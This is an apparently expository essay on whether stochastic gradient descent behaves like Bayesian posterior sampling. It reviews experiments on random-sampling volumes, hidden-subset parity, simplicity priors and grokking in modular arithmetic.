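In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020), Mingard and colleagues concluded that training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is almost like sampling at random from the Bayesian posterior. They trained a million copies of a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each copy started from different random weights, saw the same 10,000 training images, and stopped training as soon as it classified all of them correctly. They then recorded how each copy labelled the same 100 test images, and treated that list of 100 labels as the function it had learned. There are 2^100 possible lists, or about 10^30. To sample from the posterior, they drew another million lists from the Gaussian-process approximation to the same network.

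The same few tens of lists made up 90 percent of the probability under each method. The two methods' probabilities for a given list typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the posterior.

A few ambiguous images could produce this match, even among 10^30 possibilities. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others, and that errors on different images were roughly independent. Suppose that both methods nearly always get 94 of the images right but are inconsistent on the other six. Both will then produce the same common lists, of which there are at most 2^6 = 64. On this reading, the test shows that the two methods are inconsistent on the same images, and to about the same degree.

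Even so, a closely related learner did worse on the same test. The *neural tangent kernel* approximates gradient descent in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps. Its average error of 1.69 percent was between the other two, but its lists covered only 66 percent of SGD's probability, compared with 98 percent for lists from the posterior. So learners with similar accuracy don't necessarily produce the same functions.

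The posterior also matched the results of four variants of SGD and of convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing. It matched those of a recurrent network trained on film reviews less closely. On handwritten digits, the match became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

The match was much worse when the experimenters randomised 20 percent of the training labels. The posterior's error was 5.8 percent and SGD's was 13.4 percent. The lists that both methods found held 99 percent of the posterior probability but only 24 percent of SGD's. Mingard and colleagues think the match worsened because wrong labels make the posterior flatter, so differences in volume are too small to outweigh the other things that affect where training ends up.

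Training choices also affect the error. When Mingard and colleagues used Adam and a different loss function, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent, although the posterior doesn't depend on batch size. They call such effects second-order. They think the prior explains why networks generalise at all, and tuning explains how a network that already generalises can do better. That seems reasonable for this task, since both errors are far below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

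Their argument that SGD should resemble sampling is heuristic. If the weight settings for one function fill a vastly larger volume than those for another, more starting points probably lead to the first function. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a more exact argument from physics, comparing SGD to a particle that heat jostles as it rolls downhill. SGD would sample from the posterior if the noise from its small batches had the right overall strength and were the same in every direction and everywhere in weight space. In real networks the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Mingard and colleagues also stopped training as soon as the networks fitted the data, which probably left SGD no time to reach the equilibrium in which it would sample this way.

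Another weakness of the comparison is that the posterior comes from the infinite-width approximation. The most precise version also requires outputs close to −1 or 1, not just correct labels, so it excludes networks that only barely get a training image right, which guess and check would accept.

### Guess and check on images

Guess and check avoids the wide-network approximation because it samples actual networks. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used it to argue for the volume hypothesis. An earlier paper, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had suggested the same. It compared 13 training methods, two of which used no gradients, and found that all of them generalised far better than a linear model.

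Chiang and colleagues used a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that correctly classified a training set of between 2 and 32 images from two classes. These networks generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD, even though a network of this size can classify all the training images correctly and get all 10,000 test images wrong.

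However, this was true only when they compared networks with similar loss. Loss is lower when a network classifies the training images correctly by a wider margin, and most randomly sampled networks that fit the images do so by a narrow margin. In slides for a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that without sorting networks by loss, "SGD would perform much much better".

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment and traced much of the agreement to SGD's starting weights. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are larger than usual and make the network's outputs very large. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient are almost zero, so SGD stops while the decision boundary is still close to the training images.

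With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy from these large weights, and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. From standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent. The change in weight scale did not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this network changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class. Networks found by guess and check therefore made between four and five times as many errors as networks trained by SGD from standard weights.

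Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training almost always improved their test accuracy. They concluded that functions that generalise as well as those SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the training data.

Their second objection concerns how to compare losses. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that classifies the training data correctly lowers its loss, so the loss means little until one corrects for scale. Chiang and colleagues corrected for it by dividing the output by the size of each layer's weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. This measure grows with width even when the layer leaves its input unchanged. Such a layer has size 10 if it passes on 100 signals and size 20 if it passes on 400.

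Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image, which comes closer to measuring an image's distance from the decision boundary. As the network widened, random fits at a given loss got better under the original correction but worse under the new one. Comparisons between networks of different widths at equal loss therefore depend heavily on the correction, so they base their main conclusions on plain average accuracy, which needs no correction.

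### Width and depth

On that measure, Peleg and Hein found that widening the network helped SGD but barely helped guess and check. They used a fully connected network, a small residual network and LeNet, with up to 32 handwritten digits or 24 photographs. The share of random networks that fitted the data also stayed about the same as width increased. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Adding layers made random fits worse and rarer, while SGD either stayed level or got worse. They suspect that depth would help random networks too if there were more data, but guess and check is too slow to test this.

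Alexander and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about width and the opposite one about depth, in their theorems on recovering a low-rank matrix with a product of weight matrices. Depth helps there because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all the others, which makes it almost a matrix of rank one. Their theorem assumes that the target also has rank one. Deep random products therefore resemble the target before any data are used, and the ones that fit the measurements are very likely to be close to it. This is a clear case of generalisation coming from the prior, but only because the prior happens to suit the target.

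Their experiments used 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements. Guess and check got worse as width increased and better as depth increased, as the theorems predict. The same happened with a leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover.

The theoretical comparison with gradient descent is not quite like for like, because the guarantee that Alexander and colleagues cite for gradient descent requires tiny starting weights. Their maximum variance falls by a factor of more than 10,000 each time the width doubles. Starting so close to zero is widely thought to steer gradient descent towards low-rank matrices, whereas guess and check draws weights of ordinary size in their experiments. The theorem about width also keeps the required closeness of fit to the measurements constant as the width grows. It leaves open whether guess and check would do well at each width if the required fit were close enough,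 although Alexander and colleagues rule this out under stronger assumptions.

So it isn't a general rule that width hurts random sampling. For deep ReLU networks with continuous weights, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalise if a small enough network could have produced the labels, though their guarantee also weakens as the network widens.

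### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Guess and check can't go far beyond 32 images, because the chance that random weights fit the data falls very quickly as examples are added. Physicists have a similar problem when they try to count the arrangements of a material that have a given energy and those arrangements are extremely rare. The Wang–Landau algorithm, from 2001, estimates these counts without waiting for rare arrangements to turn up by chance.

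Suppose a million networks have low test accuracy and only one has high test accuracy. A walk that changes weights at random will spend about a millionth of its time at the good network. If the walk instead accepts every move to the good network but only one in a million moves away from it, it will spend equal time at each level of accuracy. The right acceptance rate depends on how many networks there are at each level, which is the unknown quantity. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess and adjusts it until the walk spends equal time at each level.

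Pakman and colleagues applied this to networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings, and "volume" simply means a number of settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that get A training images right and have test accuracy Q. The algorithm starts by assuming that g is the same everywhere, and repeats four steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine in these experiments).
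2. Calculate the new training and test accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise undo it.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, and add one to the number of visits to that pair.

The fourth step makes the walk less likely to return to pairs it has visited often. When the visits are spread almost evenly, the algorithm resets the counts, replaces f with its square root and continues. The factor f starts at about 2.718, and Pakman and colleagues stopped when it was within about 0.001 percent of 1.

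The method is still slow because every step requires testing the network on 10,000 images. To save time, they only looked at networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a range about ten percentage points wide. They chose the range by trial and error so that it contained the peak, then divided the range among four or six walks that occasionally swapped networks. Their largest run took 645 hours, or almost 27 days.

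Among networks with no training errors, the number of settings at each test accuracy falls steeply on both sides of the peak, so a randomly chosen one would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. Pakman and colleagues treat the peak as the accuracy of random sampling. This would be wrong if there were a second, higher peak outside the range they chose, but their trial runs make that unlikely.

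### Evidence that random networks do better

Before this, physicists had used versions of the algorithm on networks with continuous weights. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied a small fully connected network for classifying points on a spiral. Among the weight settings with no training errors, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth.

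In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues found something similar on several tasks. "Entropy" here means the logarithm of the volume, not the share of 1s in a truth table. At low training loss, the largest volume was generally at test accuracies similar to or higher than those SGD reached. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

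These results support the volume hypothesis. But where random networks do better than SGD, the results also count against the idea that SGD acts like random sampling, because SGD would then do as well as the random networks.

SGD's disadvantage may be greatest in *grokking*, where a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the early fitting to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass instead of a crystal. On this account, gradient methods settle too quickly and get stuck at weights that fit the data but generalise badly. The paper reports a larger high-entropy advantage than earlier work had found.

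Trained and sampled networks can also differ even when their test accuracy is equal. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared the two on arithmetic with remainders, then made both memorise noisy new data. The sampled networks kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of SGD, fell to about 75 percent.

### From 30 to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues wanted to explain why Peleg and Hein found random sampling so much worse than SGD when Yang and colleagues didn't. They suspected that training set size was the reason, so they tested 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Both datasets have ten classes. They used three networks: a base model, a deeper one with an extra convolutional layer, and a wider one with twice as many units in its hidden fully connected layer.

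For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect. This method keeps a real-valued copy of each weight for gradient descent to adjust, and uses only its sign when the network computes an output. They used both full-batch gradient descent (GD), which uses all the training images at every step, and SGD.

When the number of MNIST examples increased from 30 to 600, the base model's accuracy rose from 28.5 to 75.0 percent with random sampling and from 58.7 to 88.5 percent with gradient descent. The gap between the two methods fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues found similar falls elsewhere and concluded that the advantage of gradient training generally diminishes as the data grow.

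But this gap had to shrink, because with 600 examples random networks were wrong on only 25.0 percent of test images, and even a perfect learner could not have beaten them by 30.2 points. The ratio of the error rates is a fairer comparison. With 30 examples, the error rates were 71.5 percent for random sampling and 41.3 percent for gradient descent, a ratio of 1.73. With 600 examples, they were 25.0 and 11.5 percent, a ratio of 2.17, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew.

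The table gives both measures for all the networks. In each cell, the first number is for 30 training examples and the second is for 600.

| Images and network | Gap to GD (points) | Error ratio, random to GD | Gap to SGD (points) | Error ratio, random to SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 → 13.5 | 1.73 → 2.17 | 27.4 → 6.7 | 1.62 → 1.37 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 → 12.6 | 1.57 → 1.87 | 16.7 → 7.1 | 1.31 → 1.36 |
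| MNIST, wider | 28.6 → 11.9 | 1.71 → 2.08 | 27.1 → 10.2 | 1.65 → 1.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 → 9.1 | 1.66 → 1.39 | 24.6 → 8.4 | 1.56 → 1.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 → 5.4 | 1.46 → 1.19 | 17.5 → 6.8 | 1.35 → 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 → 11.5 | 1.72 → 1.56 | 25.6 → 11.7 | 1.62 → 1.58 |

All twelve gaps shrank, but five of the twelve error ratios rose, all of them on MNIST. Every ratio fell on Fashion-MNIST, so random sampling caught up somewhat there. The results for SGD are mixed, and some are too noisy to interpret. For example, SGD's accuracy for the base model on MNIST with 600 examples was 81.7 percent, plus or minus 4.1 points, which is consistent with an error ratio from about 1.1 to 1.8.

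In all six rows of the table, both GD and SGD did better with 300 examples than random sampling did with 600. At this scale, replacing random sampling with gradient training improved results at least as much as doubling the data.

GD was also more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, image set and training set size. At least for these binary networks, the advantage over random sampling can't come from the noise of small batches, because plain gradient descent has it too.

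Widening the network slightly improved random sampling in five of six comparisons, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and extra depth had mixed effects. Pakman and colleagues attribute this to the particular networks and datasets.

### What counts as a fit

Training set size may not fully explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues found that random networks generally did as well as SGD or better, whereas Pakman and colleagues found that they did worse at every training set size tried. On MNIST, the ratio of random sampling's error to GD's was higher with 600 examples than with 30.

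The studies also differ in which networks they accept as fitting the data. Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, accepted any network that classified every training example correctly, however narrowly. Yang and colleagues used networks with low training loss, Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar loss, and Mingard and colleagues required outputs close to −1 or 1 in their most precise test. Random sampling did badly in the studies that accepted narrow fits and well in those that required more than correct classification. Chiang and colleagues also found that random networks with lower loss generalised better, even though all had perfect training accuracy.

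Part of SGD's advantage may come from continuing to widen the margin after all the labels are right. If so, a posterior that requires a good margin as well as correct labels would be a better comparison than one that requires only correct labels. I would not put much weight on this pattern alone, since the studies differ in many other ways. Peleg and Hein have evidence that widening the margin is not the whole explanation. They stopped SGD after one pass through the data, when its losses were similar to those of random fits, and the SGD networks still had higher test accuracy at equal loss.

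### Is the volume hypothesis circular?

Pakman and colleagues also object to the volume hypothesis as a basic explanation, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined". They prefer to treat it as a consequence of simplicity bias.

The claim that most of the volume of weight space that fits the training data generalises well is ill-defined for a network and a training set alone, because generalisation depends on labels outside the training set. Suppose the training data are 64 rows of seven-bit parity. A network that computes parity gets every unseen row right if the target is parity, but gets every unseen row wrong if the target agrees with parity only on the training rows. The same volume fits the training data in both cases, so most of it can't generalise well to both targets. Specifying the task, as all the experiments do, removes this problem.

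The charge of tautology is right about guess and check, whose expected accuracy is by definition the average accuracy over the fitting volume. Saying that random fits generalise because most of the volume generalises therefore explains nothing. The charge is wrong about SGD, where the hypothesis makes a further claim that could be false, that SGD finds good networks because they fill most of the volume. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD did much better than a typical network in the volume.

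The hypothesis doesn't explain why good networks should fill most of the volume for the tasks people care about. A complexity measure could explain this, provided that its definition doesn't depend on the volume. One would have to show that random weights favour functions with low complexity and that the target function has low complexity.

None of the studies of trained and sampled networks described here measured the circuit size of the functions the networks learned. Mingard and colleagues scored functions by their critical sample ratio and found that those with lower scores had higher posterior probability and fewer errors. Peleg and Hein measured margins. Both measures describe how close images are to a decision boundary, which is weak evidence of how many gates a function needs. The other studies mostly recorded test accuracy or loss.

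Circuit size would be hard to measure in the image experiments. A list of labels for 100 images doesn't determine a classifier, and a circuit that only labels those 100 images correctly could be much smaller than one that classifies digits in general. Functions of four bits would be easier, since their exact circuit sizes are known. One could run SGD and guess-and-check on the same rows of a truth table and compare the circuit sizes of the functions they find.

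## Small circuits that gradient descent does not find

Gradient descent can fail to find a function that has a small circuit and holds nearly all of the posterior. The posterior depends only on how much of the weight space fits the data, but training also needs a downhill path from its starting weights to the function. The clearest example is parity on a hidden subset of the input bits, where no such path exists.

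### Parity on a hidden subset

Suppose there are 100 input bits and the label is the parity of 50 of them, but the learner is not told which 50. A circuit of 49 XOR gates computes the label, and 120 random examples are almost always enough to identify the right subset. There are about 10^29 possible subsets, and the parity of a wrong one matches the label on a random example half of the time, so the chance that any wrong subset fits all 120 examples is less than one in ten million.

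The LessWrong post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* explains that each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination on about 200 examples quickly recovers the subset. Bayesian learning in the mean-field regime also needs only polynomially many examples.

To see why gradient descent has trouble, write the bits and the label as −1 and 1, so that parity is a product. Let y be the label, f the network's output, and g the rate at which f changes with one particular weight. If the loss is ½(y − f)², its gradient for that weight is

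average of (f · g) − average of (y · g).

Only the second term, the correlation between g and the target parity, depends on the hidden subset. Parities of different subsets are uncorrelated, so the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most the average of g². If there are M candidate subsets, the typical correlation is at most 1/√M of the size of g. For 10^29 subsets, that is 3 × 10^−15. Estimating the gradient from B random examples adds an error of about 1/√B, so the second term exceeds the error only if each step uses roughly 10^29 examples.

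The signal grows once the network has combined most of the right bits. If g is already the parity of some of those bits multiplied by a function of the other bits, all that remains is to find the bits that complete the subset.

| Right bits already combined | Candidates for the rest | Typical signal, relative to g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^29 | 3 × 10^−15 |
| 25 | 5 × 10^19 | 10^−10 |
| 40 | 8 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^−6 |
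| 48 | 1,326 | 0.03 |
| 49 | 51 | 0.14 |

With 48 of the right bits in place, a few thousand examples per step would be enough. But training gets no signal towards that point, because the parity of those 48 bits agrees with the target on exactly half of all inputs, no better than guessing. The LessWrong post calls this a "lack of incremental pathways".

Theorems in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) support this calculation. For parity over a hidden subset of the input bits, a method that uses polynomially many gradients does almost no better than chance if those gradients contain tiny errors. The paper extends this result to finite training sets. In both versions an adversary chooses the errors, which is harsher than ordinary rounding.

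The theorems cover methods that use only gradients averaged over many examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that deep networks trained with SGD can be more powerful than networks trained with full gradients. Kim and Suzuki point out that SGD can therefore, in principle, learn parity in polynomial time. The claim in the LessWrong post that the obstacle applies to every polynomial-size architecture is therefore too strong, though there is no sign that ordinary networks avoid the obstacle.

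Gradient descent can learn the parity of a small subset of bits, but the number of steps it needs rises steeply with the size of the subset. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture, proved under some assumptions, that ordinary fully connected networks need about n^(k−1) gradient steps to learn the parity of k hidden bits out of n. With 100 bits, that is 10,000 steps for three hidden bits and 10^18 for ten. Each extra hidden bit adds one XOR gate to the circuit and multiplies the number of steps by 100. The number of examples needed to identify the subset rises much more slowly, from about 20 for three hidden bits to about 50 for ten.

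Wrong labels make the problem hard for other methods too, since Gaussian elimination relies on every equation being right. The fastest algorithm for noisy parity in Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* takes slightly less than exponential time.

### Giving the intermediate XORs as targets

The picture changes in the easier version of the task mentioned earlier, where every intermediate XOR in a binary tree is also a target. Each target is then the XOR of just two values that the network already has. Among 100 bits there are 4,950 pairs instead of 10^29 subsets, so the typical signal is about 1/70 of the size of g. (The number of pairs grows to about 11,000 as the earlier XORs join the list of possible inputs.)

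Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn from such targets in a single gradient step, if training supplies the correct earlier XORs at each stage. Their transformer takes a weighted average of the earlier values and applies a fixed function to it. The average of two bits is 0 if they differ and −1 or 1 if they agree. The fixed function maps 0 to −1 and both −1 and 1 to 1, so its output is the product of the two bits. The transformer only has to learn which two positions to average. The theorem is weak evidence about transformers in general because this architecture is so well suited to parity, but it shows that parity was hard to learn because the circuit was hard to find.

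The intermediate values can be removed later in training. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with one layer for each level of the tree. With eight hidden bits, there are seven XORs on three levels. The first stage of training includes the results of all seven, the second hides the four lowest, and the third leaves only the final answer as a target. They proved that the number of stages grows only as log₂ k and the number of examples only polynomially. The trained network computes the parity in one pass without outputting intermediate values. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a similar contrast for the parity of all the input bits, with a good learning guarantee when there are intermediate steps and a much weaker one without them.

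Gradient descent can therefore find a compact parity circuit when the extra targets specify that circuit gate by gate. This is not evidence that training favours small circuits when the network is given only inputs and labels.

Networks don't always use the steps they are given. A comment in the discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* describes experiments with deep networks on XOR tasks of this kind. For 8-bit parity, the first layer already picked up some of the 8-bit XOR. For 16-bit parity, the early layers clearly learned the 4-bit and 8-bit XORs first, and the network then combined them. The commenter called the result "weird". One possible reason is that a direct route is feasible at 8 bits but not at 16. The commenter gave no numbers, and the work was still in progress.

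### How large a parity ordinary networks can learn

The theorems describe what happens as the number of bits grows, but they don't establish where practical training starts to fail. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, measured this in more than 50,000 training runs. The label was the parity of a randomly chosen half of the input bits. One network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network, with 320 units in each hidden layer. The other was a small transformer that read the bits one at a time and had about 35 times as many weights. Paren trained them with Adam and AdamW, usually for 10,000 steps of 256 examples.

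With 8,000 training examples, both networks reliably learned the parity of 8 hidden bits among 16. They saw at most an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs and classified the rest correctly, although many other functions fit the same data. This result supports a minimal-circuit prior, since seven gates can compute the target. With 80,000 examples, the MLP could learn parities on inputs of up to 22 bits, 11 of them hidden.

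The transformer got worse with more data. The table shows its accuracy on 18 bits, first with 10,000 training steps and then with the number of steps proportional to the number of examples.

| Training examples | Training / test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training / test accuracy, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
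| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |
| 240,000 | not reported | 100% / 100% |
| New examples at every step | 50.0% / 50.0% | not reported |

(The two runs with 8,000 examples both took 10,000 steps, so the difference of five points in their test accuracy gives a rough idea of the random variation.)

An exact Bayesian learner would not behave like this, because additional correct examples can only help it rule out wrong subsets. The transformer's training accuracy was low on the larger datasets, so it had not fitted them within 10,000 steps. Training for longer solved the problem at 18 bits but not at 22. At 22 bits, the transformer reached 90.4 percent training accuracy on 24,000 examples but only 77.1 percent on 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. Paren suspects that more varied data make the gradient noisier relative to its signal, but did not test this.

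When Paren made some labels disagree with the parity, the MLP often memorised the wrong labels. The transformer did better than the MLP with noisy labels but worse on large parities. The two networks also differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, so we can't attribute these differences in performance to architecture alone.

In one experiment, each input contained five weak features, each of which predicted the label 60 percent of the time, and one strong feature, a hidden parity that always predicted it. With 8,000 examples, both networks reached about 99.9 percent training accuracy, but they generally failed to use the strong feature when it had 10 or more bits. A 10-bit feature is the XOR of five bits, which takes four gates to compute, and it fits every training example. A rule that returned the smallest circuit would almost certainly have found it, whereas the trained networks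 memorised the data. Nobody has sampled the posterior for this task, so it is unclear whether random networks that fit the data would have done any better.

### The easiest next circuit

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, an essay from a 2023 AI safety research programme, proposes that training repeatedly adds whichever useful circuit is easiest to reach from the current weights, rather than favouring the simplest solution. Training would then produce a collection of shallow circuits that each reduce the loss, even if a single, more elegant circuit would be smaller overall.

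The essay compares a solution that needs 20 parameters to be right all at once with one made of two circuits of 10 parameters each. Suppose each parameter has an even chance of being right. Random search would need about a million tries to find the first solution. If each circuit in the second solution reduces the loss by itself, the search can keep one circuit while it looks for the other, and needs only about 1,000 tries for each.

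The two solutions have equal posterior probability because both fix 20 parameters. The accounts differ when the divisible solution is slightly larger. If each half needed 12 parameters, the single circuit would be 16 times as probable under the posterior, but step-by-step search would still find the two halves more than 100 times sooner. Parity is the extreme case because no part of the solution reduces the loss on its own.

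The account predicts that a network will learn several solutions to a task if they are about equally easy. In the essay's test, images combined a handwritten digit and a background pattern, either of which was enough to give the label. The network learned to use both, at similar rates, whereas under a smallest-circuit rule it would have learned only one. However, a network that uses both can correctly label images in which one of the two is ambiguous. This lowers its loss, so a posterior that rewards low loss might also favour it.

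A related argument concerns *pseudorandom functions*, which cryptographers design to look random to anyone without a secret key. A moderately sized circuit can compute such a function if the key is built in, and so can a network with the key in its weights. By the counting arguments, random weights therefore compute it with a probability that is small but far higher than under a uniform distribution over functions. If the key has 128 bits, about 150 one-bit outputs are in principle enough to identify it, and with enough data the posterior would concentrate on the right function. SGD would almost never find that function, because if it did, it would be an efficient way to predict the outputs without the key, which the design is meant to prevent.

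This argument applies to every efficient learning method, not just SGD, but it assumes, without proof, that the cryptography is secure. The argument that parity is hard for gradient methods needs no such assumption. Both arguments show that SGD fails to match the posterior on some targets that have small circuits. Both are consistent with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found on handwritten digits, where there are many partial solutions.

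### The circuit that networks learn for modular addition

Testing these accounts on a trained network requires knowing which circuit it learned. Researchers have worked this out in detail for modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number such as 113. The task is the standard example of grokking. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a small transformer that is trained on 30 percent of the pairs and fits them early. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs later jumps from chance to nearly 100 percent within a few thousand steps.

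The circuit that forms around that time uses trigonometry. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole-number frequencies k. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs with the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and its counterpart for the sine, which gives the angle for the sum a + b. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over its frequencies. At the right answer every cosine equals 1. At a wrong answer the cosines partly cancel.

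In principle one frequency is enough, because the right answer always scores highest. But the right answer then scores 1 and the best wrong one 0.9985, a gap of only 0.0015. With the frequencies 1, 20 and 45, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong one 2.71, so the gap is nearly 200 times as wide. Trained networks use several frequencies, so they don't learn the smallest circuit, even among circuits of this trigonometric kind.

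Measured in logic gates, the learned circuit is far larger than the smallest one. Numbers below 113 fit in seven bits, so an ordinary binary adder, followed by a circuit that subtracts 113 when necessary, takes about 70 two-input gates. The network receives each number as a separate symbol and scores 113 separate answers, and converting to and from that format brings the total to perhaps 1,000. Computing the trigonometric method directly takes about two multiplications per answer for each frequency. At roughly 500 gates per multiplication with 8-bit numbers, that is more than 100,000 gates per frequency. The trigonometric circuit suits a network because networks multiply and add real numbers, whereas carrying digits takes a long chain of dependent steps.

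*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) suggests another measure of complexity, the share of all pairs that a network must be trained on before it generalises. That share falls as the modulus rises, so larger moduli would count as simpler. But the binary adder gets larger with the modulus, so this measure does not track circuit size.

No 2025 or 2026 study appears to compare circuits recovered from gradient-trained networks with the smallest possible ones. The closest evidence is still from *A Tale of Two Circuits*, in which training did not find a four-unit network that computes parity.

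The easiest-next-circuit account fits the use of several frequencies, because each one improves the scores by itself. According to the low-hanging-fruit essay, the frequencies form one after another during training, but they often appear in pairs or triples, which would be unlikely under a purely greedy search. A posterior weighted towards low loss would also favour several frequencies, because of the wider gap.

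Evidence about the learning rate distinguishes the accounts better. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) trained networks on 20 percent of the pairs for addition modulo 127. Adam found the trigonometric solution with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but with 0.005 it found a solution that didn't generalise, such as memorisation. The architecture, data and posterior were the same, so the path that training took determined which circuit it found.

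### Volume, weight norm and the delay

Parity is a target that gradient descent practically never finds. In grokking it finds the generalising solution late, which raises the question of whether that solution is rare or merely slow to reach. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* measured the volumes directly, using a version of the Wang–Landau method on a one-layer transformer. It covered three tasks modulo 67, with half of the pairs for training:

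- x + y, which the network learns easily;
- x² + y, which it learns with more difficulty;
- x³ + xy² + y, which it never learns.

On the first two tasks, networks that generalised filled far more volume than networks that had only memorised, at the same low training loss. The volume did not shrink at any point between memorising and generalising, so the study concluded there is no "entropy barrier", a bottleneck of rare networks that training must pass through. On these tasks the posterior gives the generalising solution more probability from the start, but AdamW takes a long time to find it.

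On the third task, by contrast, networks that did not generalise occupied the largest volume at low training loss, although a few networks reached about 20 percent accuracy, against 1.5 percent for guessing. A short formula defines this function, yet random sampling would fail on it too, so gradient descent is not always the reason that training misses a rule that looks simple.

The volumes depend on the assumed distribution of each weight, which the study took to be uniform over a range that covers normal training. When the study instead fixed the weight norm at 30, grokking largely disappeared and the trained networks were much closer to typical sampled networks.

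Researchers disagree about whether the generalising circuit also has the smallest weight norm. As the volume study describes, Varma and colleagues argued that networks switch to the generalising circuit because it produces the same outputs with smaller weights, while Kumar and colleagues found generalising solutions with larger weights than memorising ones. The study's own experimental optimiser, WanD, which adds random motion to training, solved modular addition in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, even though the weight norm rose to about 175. Small weights are therefore not necessary for generalising. But the norm also includes weights that hardly affect the output, so a large total doesn't show that the circuit itself has a large norm. The study suggests that volume is a better measure of efficiency than norm, because an efficient circuit leaves more of the weights free to vary.

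If generalising networks are so common, something else must explain the delay. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, tracked how far a network's weights moved during training on x² + y. The distance covered in 20 passes through the data fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first hundred passes, by which time the network had memorised the training set, and later to about 0.0001. They then swapped a random 1 percent of the weights within each layer whenever the weights' path became too straight. This shortened the delay substantially, and adding strong random noise to the weights had a similar effect.

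Other studies disagree about the obstacle. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes a barrier that grows while the network memorises and that the network must eventually escape. Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, found that the generalising solution lies in a sharp, narrow basin and that noise of equal strength in every direction did not produce grokking. They argue that generalisation requires the uneven noise of adaptive optimisers such as AdamW. This may be compatible with the results of Chan and colleagues, who added their noise to a network already training with an adaptive optimiser.

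The volume study doesn't rule out such barriers. It added up all the networks with a given training loss and test accuracy, wherever they were in weight space. A large total can consist of many narrow regions, and it doesn't show whether a low-loss path connects any of them to the point where training stalled. Guess and check doesn't need such a path, because it draws each network independently.
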